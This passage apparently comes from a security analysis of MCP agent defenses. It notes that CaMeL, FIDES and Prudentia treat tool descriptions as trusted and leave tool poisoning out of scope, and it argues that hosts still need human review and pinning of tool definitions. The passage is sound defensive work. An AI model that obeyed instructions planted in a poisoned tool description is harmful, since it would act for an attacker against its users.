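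A more basic limitation for MCP is that CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues state that tool poisoning is outside the scope of all three. A poisoned description would reach the planning model with a trusted label. A host could label descriptions from outside servers as untrusted, but the planning model has to read them before it can choose a tool. Its context would then be untrusted from the start, and the policy would block every consequential action. A host that uses one of these designs with outside servers therefore still needs someone to review each tool definition, and it needs pinning to ensure that the model reads the reviewed text.
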